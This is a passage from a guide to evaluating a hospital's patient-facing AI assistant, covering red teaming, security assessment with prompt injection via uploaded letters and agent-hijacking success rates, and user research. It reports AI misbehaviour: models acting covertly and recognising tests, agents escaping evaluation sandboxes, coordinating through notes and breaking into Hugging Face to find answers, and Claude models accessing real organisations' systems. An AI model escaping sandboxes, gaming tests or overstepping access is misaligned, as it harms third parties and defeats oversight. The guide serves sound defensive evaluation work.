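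The researchers also read the models' explanations and found correct answers supported by false reasoning, including descriptions of features in an image that the model had not received. A hospital should therefore not accept a convincing explanation as proof that the assistant has read an upload. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

GPT-4o's result shows why the scoring rule matters as much as the perturbation. The model scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without the image, far below chance, mostly because it refused to answer. If a patient's photograph of a rash fails to upload, refusing to name the rash is the safest response, but a scoring rule that counts only correct diagnoses would rank GPT-4o last for it. The hospital can avoid this mistake by basing its pass criterion on the hazard, which here is false reassurance, and by giving credit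 when the model asks the patient to upload the photograph again.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Part of the pattern also comes from the benchmarks. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions can be solved from the text alone, so the small drop on JAMA does not show that a model copes well without images.

### Red teaming step by step

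Red teamers adapt their questions to the system's answers, whereas a perturbation test follows a fixed plan. If the assistant gives an odd answer about a child's fever, the tester can ask about a younger child, a higher temperature or a second symptom until the fault is clear. The results therefore depend heavily on who the testers are and how they work.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They found no agreement on scope, methods or reporting, and wrote questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

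Organisers first set the scope by deciding which version to test, which safeguards to switch on, what harm to look for, and how much risk is acceptable. Some of the six exercises had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, but broad aims like finding "harmful" behaviour were more common. Developers hoped that a broad aim would lead testers to try many different things, but when time was short it often narrowed the testing, because testers kept returning to areas where harmful outputs were easy to get.

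Recruitment affects what a team can find. The testers in the six exercises were invited experts, crowdworkers or members of the public, or other language models. Experts usually had more time and explored difficult areas in more depth. The hospital would want an emergency nurse, who knows which complaints sound harmless but aren't, and someone who books appointments for elderly parents, though neither needs to know how a language model works.

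In an exercise at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated how successful the attempt had been. The company published all 38,961 attempts, which let other researchers study them and test other models. Feffer and colleagues cite the exercise as an example of testers with limited time returning to the same kinds of risk.

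Someone then has to judge which attempts count as failures. In the Anthropic exercise, reviewers often disagreed about this. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts, and reported the same difficulty. A model may refuse at the start of a reply and comply later in it, give a harmful answer once and not again, or answer a dangerous question with made-up instructions. Most teams used a language model or other software to judge at least part of the output because there is so much of it. One competition produced more than two million conversations. But one interviewee found that an automatic judge gave the same prompt different scores at different times. Eight of the 22 said that people checked some of the results.

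The hospital has a smaller task and can have doctors judge every suspected failure. It still needs a written rule, for example that a reply fails if it could delay care the patient needs. Without one, a reviewer might pass a reply because it sounds cautious.

The last step is to write the report. Organisers of only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful output, and some withheld details as too sensitive. A useful report also covers what the team did not try. If the hospital's board reads only that testers found eleven faults, it cannot tell whether they spent an hour or a month on letters, or whether anyone tested the assistant in a language other than English.

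Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every concern about AI safety verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. They are criticizing public claims and vague definitions, and they acknowledge that companies may do better work in private. Most of the criticism does not apply to a well-defined exercise, because outsiders can see what it covered.

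### Context, conversation and user

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that red teams can miss risks because of how they think about risk. Twenty of the 22 practitioners described red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, some of which make a model misbehave, and they tried to cover as much of that space as they could. To the other two, it meant classifying outputs as offensive or contradictory. Both approaches treat harm as a property of the text and largely ignore the person who reads it.

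This leaves out context, among other things. Practitioners who reused an existing collection of prompts also adopted its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. Many prompts in these collections were near-copies of one another, so the collections were less varied than their size suggested. Legal and cultural differences also made harm hard to judge. One practitioner could not decide whether prompts about cannabis were harmful because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Several practitioners saw that experts from other fields could help, but none of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

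Nineteen practitioners studied single prompts with single replies, and only three studied longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. Conversation length matters in the hospital even if nobody means any harm. A patient may mention chest pain in the first message, spend the next eight arranging a dermatology appointment, and leave without any advice about the chest pain, even though each reply would look fine if judged alone.

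The practitioners also rarely considered who the user was, and assessed harm to people in general rather than to specific groups such as children or older adults. Advice to rest and drink plenty of fluids is sensible for most adults with a fever, but it could be fatal for someone having chemotherapy, because their fever can signal an infection that kills within days. Testers could try prompts about every common symptom and still never test a fever in a chemotherapy patient.

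The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The recruiters chose people who publish or reuse prompt collections, which have to be general enough for others to use. A company team that tests one product may think quite differently. The Microsoft team, for example, considers what a model will be used for. The study is good evidence about public red-teaming data and the people who build it, and that is reason enough for a hospital not to rely on a downloaded collection. A scope based on the hospital's own hazard analysis would already specify the patient, the situation and the harm.

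### When the tests find nothing

A red team that finds no faults has not shown that the system is safe. The rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate from red-team results, just as it can't for deliberate attacks, because five testers who make 300 attempts without a failure may all have had the same few ideas. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that no collection of attacks is representative, since new ones keep appearing.

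The hospital can at least check how observant its testers are. Before the exercise, an engineer could plant ten faults in a copy of the assistant, such as a wrong emergency number or a leaflet for the wrong age group. If the team finds nine of them and nothing else, the hospital can have some confidence that the assistant has few other faults of a similar kind. If the team finds only three, its failure to find other faults is weak evidence that there are none.

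Stress tests based on a hazard analysis have a related weakness because people test for what they have already imagined. Rismani and colleagues note that the results depend on how the analysts draw the system and on their background and incentives. Doctors who list hazards for the assistant will think of missed heart attacks, but they may not think of a teenager who asks about contraception on the family tablet, where a parent later reads the conversation. Working through the list also tends to use up the available time, and a report that ticks off every item looks complete even if the list left hazards out.

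Testers still need the list, because those with a vague scope drifted towards easy targets. One practitioner interviewed set 22 categories of risk before testing began, while another collected what users had done and then sorted it into six types. The first approach guarantees that someone looks at each known risk. The second leaves room for surprises, but the sorting is more subjective. A hospital could reserve perhaps a third of its testers' hours for work outside the list and add whatever they find to the next analysis.

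Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which tested models in situations where they could act covertly, for example by breaking a rule and concealing it. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers looked for it in the reasoning that models write before answering, so they would not have counted a model that recognised a test without writing this down.

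By altering the models' written reasoning to strengthen or weaken the idea that the situation was a test, the researchers also found that the models acted covertly less often when they took it for one. Special training had cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

This matters more for some of the hospital's tests than for others. Suspecting a test cannot help a model read a blurred page, so a failure there is still informative. But it might make the model more careful, so that it asks about medication when it would otherwise have given a quick answer. The model is more likely to suspect a test if the letters use invented names like "Test Patient" and have the same date on every page. The staff can reduce the risk by basing test cases on real conversations,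 with identifying details changed. They can also check whether the assistant asks about medication as often in ordinary use as in the tests.

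## Security assessment: what an adversary can achieve

Stress testers look for conditions that make a system fail by accident. A security assessment also considers an adversary who wants the system to fail and can try again when an attempt doesn't work.

Even a long record of ordinary letters provides almost no evidence about attacks, because an attacker chooses the input and can reuse any wording that works. Security specialists therefore reason from the worst case, meaning the most damage an attacker could do with the access and effort available.

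The assessment has to limit the worst case it considers, because no system withstands unlimited effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They describe the practical goal of security work as making an attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker. To judge whether its defenses meet that goal, the hospital has to know what it is protecting and who might attack it.

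### The assessment step by step

The staff first list the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to read, change or block. The calendar is one, since an appointment at the cancer clinic can reveal a diagnosis. Others are the uploaded letters, the password that connects the assistant to the calendar, and the emergency advice.

They then write the threat model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains why this comes before any testing with the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault, it gives them personnel files. Testers with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security. The hospital might plan for these attackers:

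| Attacker | Access | Aim | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's violent former partner | His own account, through which he can upload letters | To learn when and where she has an appointment | Assault |
| A fraudster | Posts fake hospital letters to patients, who upload them | To make the assistant send patients to a false payment page | Theft of money and card details |
| Someone with a grudge against the hospital | Several accounts and a program that sends messages | To fill the calendar with false bookings | Patients wait longer for care |

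The fraudster never logs in to the assistant. The patient who uploads the letter is the victim, so checking who is logged in would not stop this attack.

Next the staff map where data comes from, who could have written it, where it goes, and what each component is allowed to do. A letter goes from the patient's phone to software that extracts its text, and the model receives that text together with the hospital's instructions. Language models often have trouble telling the two apart, which makes prompt injection possible. The assistant reads the calendar through a staff account that can open every patient's record, so instructions in a stranger's letter could cause it to read any appointment in the hospital.

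In the design review, the staff look for such paths before anyone attacks the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information it has received. The staff therefore ask what would happen if the model did whatever a letter told it to do, and find that it could look up anyone through the present calendar connection.

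A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists defences that organisations have begun to use for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One is least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires. Another is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above text from other sources. A hierarchy makes the model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source, but least privilege protects the calendar better because it limits the damage even when the model does follow them.

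The authorised attack tests whether the paths on the map work. The hospital gives written permission that states which systems the testers may attack, which accounts they may use and when they must stop. Microsoft's testers start from a harmful outcome and work backwards to the ways an attacker could bring it about. They have found that simple techniques often work as well as sophisticated attacks calculated from the model's internal numbers. In one exercise, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the same kind of request was part of an image. The hospital's testers therefore can't assume that safeguards that work in the chat box also work for photographed letters.

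Suppose testers upload 50 letters with hidden instructions to a copy of the assistant, and three of them make it reveal another invented patient's appointment. The hospital then rates the severity by what the attacker gains, what access the attack needs, and how easily someone else could repeat it. The low likelihood score that an FMEA would give the cause doesn't help here. It reflects how few patients write such letters, but the attack happens whenever someone decides to carry it out. The hospital should rate the finding as severe, because anyone with an account could use it to find a patient who is hiding from them.

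To repair the fault, the hospital could change the calendar connection so that it returns only the logged-in patient's appointments. This is better than blocking the wording in the three letters, because the next attacker would use different wording. A letter might still make the model request another patient's appointments, but the connection would not return them. Restricting the connection does not stop the fraudster, so the hospital also changes the chat window to show only links to its own website.

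The testers then re-upload the letters that worked, write new ones designed to get past the repair, and upload ordinary letters to check that nothing else has broken. For example, a filter that deletes anything resembling a command might remove "stop your old tablets and ignore the earlier dose" from a genuine letter. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks, and they recommend several rounds of attack and repair rather than one.

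### Ordinary software and ordinary users

By October 2024, the Microsoft team had carried out more than 80 red-teaming operations covering over 100 products. The team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. In the hospital example, the actor could be the former partner, the technique a hidden instruction in a letter, and the impact the disclosure of an appointment. The two weaknesses are that the model confuses data with instructions and that the calendar account has too much access. Recording weaknesses separately from techniques helps with repairs, because a reworded instruction counts as a new technique but may exploit the same weakness.

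One of the team's cases involved a flaw outside the model. An AI product that processed videos used an outdated version of a common component. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the product to contact internal systems outsiders could not reach. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. The hospital's letter reader could have the same fault, since it also opens files from strangers, and testing the model would not reveal it.

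Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack in which an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the length of each piece of text as it was sent. The remedy was again outside the model, in how the product transmits data. These cases show that a security assessment has to include the conventional software around the model as well as the model itself. They don't show how common ordinary software flaws are in AI products, because the paper describes selected cases and doesn't count findings by type.

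The actor in Microsoft's scheme need not be hostile. In one exercise, testers posed as people in distress, some of whom spoke of harming themselves, and held long conversations with a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who did nothing to provoke it than when an attacker has worked to obtain it. But they find such harms harder to assess than traditional security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and agree to rate as more or less severe. Testers may not know how often a harmful reply would recur or why it occurred, and they may disagree about whether it is harmful.

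### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

Testers often summarise an authorised attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a defined goal. The hospital's testers succeeded with 3 letters out of 50, or 6%. With so few letters, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%.

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 6% per attempt, that is 46% after ten uploads and 95% after 50. As in the rule of three, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Limiting each account to five uploads a day would slow the attacker down, but not by much if opening an account is easy.

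*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed that the rate also depends heavily on how hard the testers try. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, published these results in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Agent hijacking is a prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task instead of, or as well as, the one its user requested.

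CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. In each scenario the agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, reads data that contains the attacker's instructions. The agent ran on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which resisted the existing attacks better than most models. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on held-back office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

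The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes what attackers can do today. But both measurements were of the same model, and a buyer who had seen only the 11% would have badly underestimated the danger.

In another experiment, CAISI tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would be below one in a billion. The actual success rate was much lower than this predicts because the tasks differ in difficulty.

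Suppose single attempts at the five tasks succeed 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, an average of 57%. With 25 attempts at each task, the first four almost always succeed at least once and the last never does, so the average rises to 80%. The formula works for each task separately, but it overestimates success when applied to the average. Difficulty probably varied within each task too, because the agent was doing different legitimate work in different scenarios.

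A real attacker could exceed even the 80%, because CAISI repeated the same attacks, whereas an attacker would change one that kept failing. The hospital's 6% could also understate the risk. If one of the three successful letters works every time the testers upload it again, an attacker who finds that letter will succeed every time, even though the other 47 failed.

For these reasons, attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable. A model with a reported rate of 15% could well be safer than another supplier's model with a rate of 2%. The supplier reporting 2% may have used old public attacks, allowed one attempt at each, or counted only the theft of files as a success. The supplier reporting 15% may have paid skilled people to attack its own product for a month and counted any unwanted email as a success.

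Scoring can differ as well. In CSET's survey of red-teaming tools, more than half of the 18 that can run tests directly use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Their documentation contained no discussion of how reliable those judgements are. This is enough reason for a hospital not to choose a supplier by its reported rate, although it doesn't show how often published comparisons are wrong.

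Attack success rates are more informative when the same people attack several models under the same rules. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, but not the reverse. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore hire one team, give it equal time with each, and have it try every successful attack on both. If the team develops its attacks only on the less resistant model, the other may look safer than it is.

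### When the test itself is a security risk

A security evaluation can cause damage if the system under test escapes its test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

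The sandboxes were separate, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on this server, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An OpenAI team noticed signs of the notes and the internet access at about that time. According to the technical report accompanying OpenAI's summary, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

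The next day, agents got online again through another flaw in the same server. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and obtained credentials and some private data. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own evaluation. The repair had fixed particular flaws but kept the design that made them dangerous, in which a shared server sat between untrusted agents and the internet.

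The choice of tasks contributed too. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the server. Most of the agents already had the hidden text. They kept attacking because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the alerts that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. There is little independent evidence about the weeks before the breach. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI,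 whose own decisions are in question.

OpenAI has since begun moving risky work into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. It also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated after the breach, when it knew what to look for, that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before it happened.

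The incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran it had left it connected to the internet. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access.

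In four runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the remaining run, a model broke into a company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the company was real.

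Anthropic later revised both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

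Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved, and to monitor runs live so they can stop any that go out of bounds. Prompts should set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Anthropic has also added a pre-release test in which the environment is deliberately misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution.

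At both companies, people had examined what the model could do inside the test more carefully than what the test environment could reach. The hospital can avoid this by assessing the environment the same way it assesses the assistant. The testers' copy should contain invented patients and a separate calendar, and someone should verify this before the first attack. If a test letter makes the assistant email appointment details, the message must not be able to reach a real address. A firm that uses AI agents as attackers needs limits that the network enforces, because written limits work only if the agents follow them.

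### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the hospital has repaired the calendar connection, and a skilled team has spent weeks trying and failing to get another patient's details. Some patients still mistake the assistant's reassurance for a doctor's all-clear and stay at home. The team would have nothing to report, because this involves no attack, no data leak and no component exceeding its permissions.

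Having testers play ordinary users, as Microsoft does, reduces this blind spot but doesn't remove it. A tester who plays a worried patient isn't ill and knows how such systems work. The tester may notice that a reply could mislead someone, but won't learn how often it does.

Good security might even make the misunderstanding worse. If patients read in the chat window that the hospital encrypts every conversation and checks every letter for tampering, some may trust the medical advice more, although neither measure makes the advice more likely to be right.

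## User experience research: how people use and misread a system

To learn how often patients take the assistant's reassurance for a doctor's all-clear, and why, the hospital has to study the patients themselves.

### What each method can tell the hospital

In a think-aloud test, a participant works through a task with the system and says what they are thinking while a researcher watches and avoids helping. Suppose a participant reads "Nothing you have described points to an emergency" and says, "Good, so they've ruled it out." The researcher hears the misunderstanding as it happens. But people may read more carefully than usual when someone is watching.

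Researchers can then interview the participant to find out who "they" are. The participant may have assumed that a nurse reads every conversation. Interviews are good at uncovering beliefs that nobody had thought to ask about, but they are less reliable about past behaviour, because people forget details and give tidier reasons than they had at the time.

In a diary study, patients write a short entry each time they use the assistant over several weeks. The hospital learns what happens between conversations, such as whether a patient who was told to rest later rang the clinic anyway. Keeping people involved for that long is hard. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a four-week study of patients who used language models around real medical visits, recruited 42 people and had a final sample of 25. All of them had used such models before and 21 were women, so a hospital could not assume that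 its own patients would behave the same way.

A survey reaches far more people, but it covers only the questions someone thought to ask. It helps to ask for reasons as well as ratings. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations with two chatbots, Verity and Max. More educated participants tended to prefer Verity and less educated ones Max. Several participants explained that a consultation without a prescription had little value, and one called Verity "too passive". Simpler wording would not have changed their minds, but a researcher who saw only the ratings might have concluded that Verity's language was too difficult.

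Besides A/B tests, researchers can run other controlled experiments outside the live product to measure understanding. The hospital could show 400 people the same reply, add a line for half of them saying that no doctor or nurse has read the conversation, and ask everyone whether a doctor has ruled out an emergency. If 30% say yes without the line and 12% say yes with it, the line reduces the misunderstanding by 18 percentage points, give or take 8.

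None of this shows what people do when they are ill, so the hospital needs a field test. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes one at a large public hospital in Sichuan. The booking platform randomly gives some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment, and the medical records show the diagnoses, prescriptions and tests that follow. The results therefore don't rely on patients' memories or opinions. But the test exposes real patients to the chatbot's mistakes, so a hospital should first try its assistant on invented cases, then have a nurse read the early patient conversations as they arrive.

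### Turning recordings into findings

A dozen interviews produce hours of talk, which has to be turned into findings that someone else can check. Most researchers code the material, which means they attach a short label to each relevant passage and then group the labels.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people in Germany how urgently a described case needed care. Each person then consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, while thinking aloud, and afterwards judged the case again and explained the decision. The researchers transcribed the recordings, labelled passages, grouped the labels into categories and broader themes, and revised the groups as a team until they fitted the data. This produced eight categories under three themes, which cover what influences a decision before, during and after using the system.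 Participants used the system to gather and analyse information, but weighed it up and decided for themselves. Some found the amount of information overwhelming.

Suppose a patient tells the hospital's researchers, "It's on the hospital's website, so someone must have checked it." The researchers label this "assumes staff review". Another patient says, "They wouldn't let it say that if it wasn't true," which they label "trusts the hospital's name". Both labels fit a broader theme, that patients believe the hospital vouches for each reply. This theme suggests telling patients who has and has not read their conversation, a remedy that the sentence about emergencies would not have suggested by itself.

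Researchers risk seeing what they expect. They can guard against this by writing down what each label means, having two people label the same passages separately, and searching for patients who contradict the theme. They should also keep each finding linked to the passages behind it so that readers can check it. If three of twelve patients knew that no doctor was involved, the report should include them. It should not describe the other nine as "75% of patients", because twelve people chosen for variety are not a random sample.

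Researchers can calculate how often two coders agree, but a simple percentage overstates their reliability when one label is very common, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). In an example from MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and kappa is 0.73, although the coders must have agreed on about 96% of the comments.

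High agreement shows that two raters apply a label in the same way, but they could share a mistaken idea. Low agreement can also be informative. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters assessed twelve conversations between people and medical chatbots with an instrument designed for judging how doctors talk to patients. When a model failed to respond, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour. A hospital that got this result would need to ask patients how they interpret such a silence, because it could not learn this by training the raters further.

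### How many users a test needs

Usability tests are slow, so researchers have long wanted to know how few participants they need. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed five user tests and six expert reviews of interfaces. In their model, if one user has a chance λ of revealing an average problem, then n users reveal a share 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of all the problems. The chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds has the same form.

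The average λ in these studies was 0.31. At that value, five users find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, of the problems, which is the basis of the popular advice that five users are enough. But λ ranged from 0.12 for a test of an office suite to 0.58 for an expert review of a telephone banking system. At 0.12, five users find only 47% of the problems.

Rare problems are much harder to find. If a misunderstanding affects 5% of patients, the chance that at least one of five participants shows it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The hospital would need 59 participants for a 95% chance. In ordinary use, with 500 conversations a day, it would affect about 25 patients daily. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that the 85% figure applies to problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks tested. Nobody can know what share of all problems a test has found.

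Using one average λ for every problem also makes the forecast too optimistic. Suppose half the assistant's problems each affect 57% of patients and the other half each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five users find about 98% of the common problems and 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall instead of the forecast 84%. Nielsen and Landauer knew that a single λ was a simplification. Their curves fitted most of the data well but tended to slightly underestimate the total number of problems.

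The formula is more useful once a test has begun, because the overlap between the problems found with different participants indicates how many remain. If one session reveals 12 problems on average and a pair of sessions reveals 20 different ones, λ is 2 − 20/12, or 0.33, and the estimated total number of problems is 12/0.33, or about 36. Nielsen and Landauer found such estimates highly variable with two or three participants and reasonably consistent from about six.

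The hospital also has to decide whom to invite. Nielsen (2000) recommends three or four users from each group when testing two groups, and three from each when there are more. Each group can be smaller than if it were tested alone, because some difficulties are common to everyone. For the hospital, the groups might be parents of small children, older patients, and people who write in a second language. Nine participants would probably reveal the problems that most patients have, but three second-language patients would have only a 27% chance of revealing a problem that affects a tenth of their group. Small tests therefore work best in rounds, with the hospital fixing the problems it finds before inviting new participants.

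### Analysts who watch the same session

Researchers can report a participant's misunderstanding only if they notice it. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed videotapes of the same four sessions and together listed 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Agreement was higher for severe problems, but only 41% of those appeared on all four lists, and 22% appeared on just one.

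Evaluators assessing the same system can report different usability problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of three usability methods and found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both reported divided by the number at least one reported. If each reports ten problems and five are the same, agreement is 5 out of 15, or 33%. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the methods Hertzum and Jacobsen examined.

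A problem that only one evaluator lists may be real. That evaluator may have noticed a patient scroll past the emergency number while the others were listening to what she said. But it may equally be one person's overinterpretation. The hospital should have at least two people analyse each recording separately, then review the video together to resolve any disagreements. Differences between analysts also matter when the hospital tests a repair. If one analyst finds fifteen problems before the repair and another finds nine afterwards, the assistant may not have improved.

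### When the system answers differently each time

Usability testing developed around software that responds the same way each time someone presses the same button, but language models can respond differently to the same input. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own laboratory studies, two of in-car assistants and two of image tools for designers, to see how this affected testing.

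When a participant struggled, it was hard to tell whether the cause was the interface, the way they asked, or an unusually poor output. Standard questionnaires did not separate these causes. In one of the in-car studies, interviews showed that made-up answers and delays had often influenced participants' scores on the System Usability Scale, which researchers normally use to judge the interface. A hospital that got a low score for this reason might redesign its chat window when the problem was the model.

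Participants also fell back on familiar habits, because they couldn't learn how an unpredictable system responded to new ways of using it. Some designers typed instructions even though they could have drawn on the image.

Variation in a system's outputs also reduces the chance of finding a problem. Suppose the assistant gives a misleading reply in 30% of conversations about dizziness, half the people who receive it misread it, and the analyst notices 60% of the misreadings. Then λ is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.09, and five participants reveal the problem only 38% of the time. If everyone received the misleading reply and the analyst noticed every misreading, λ would be 0.5 and five participants would almost certainly reveal the problem.

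One solution is to show every participant the same stored replies, which allows a fair comparison between two wordings but prevents a real conversation. Park and colleagues therefore recommend matching the study's realism to its question. They also advise researchers to ask about participants' earlier experience, offer a practice period, log errors and delays as they occur, and combine questionnaires with interviews. The hospital could use stored replies to test the sentence about emergencies, and the live assistant to see whether patients mention the symptom that matters. These recommendations come from researchers' reflections on their own work, and nobody has yet compared studies that follow them with studies that don't. However, logging each reply takes little effort and makes the cause of a bad session much easier to trace.

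### A randomised study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* provides the best evidence that a system can fail because of how people interact with it. In this randomised study, language models named relevant conditions far more often on their own than when people used them. The study's design also shows how to locate such failures.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems people might have at home, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right next step, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what mattered.

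The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The groups had a similar mix of people, chosen to resemble the national population. Participants with a model could ask it as much as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. For each of up to two scenarios, participants said which service the patient needed and which conditions had led to that choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

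They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions, and searched the participants' conversations for the conditions the models mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation | Chose the right next step, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

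In their own answers, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who had a model. The groups did not differ significantly on the next step. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

### Where the exchange broke down

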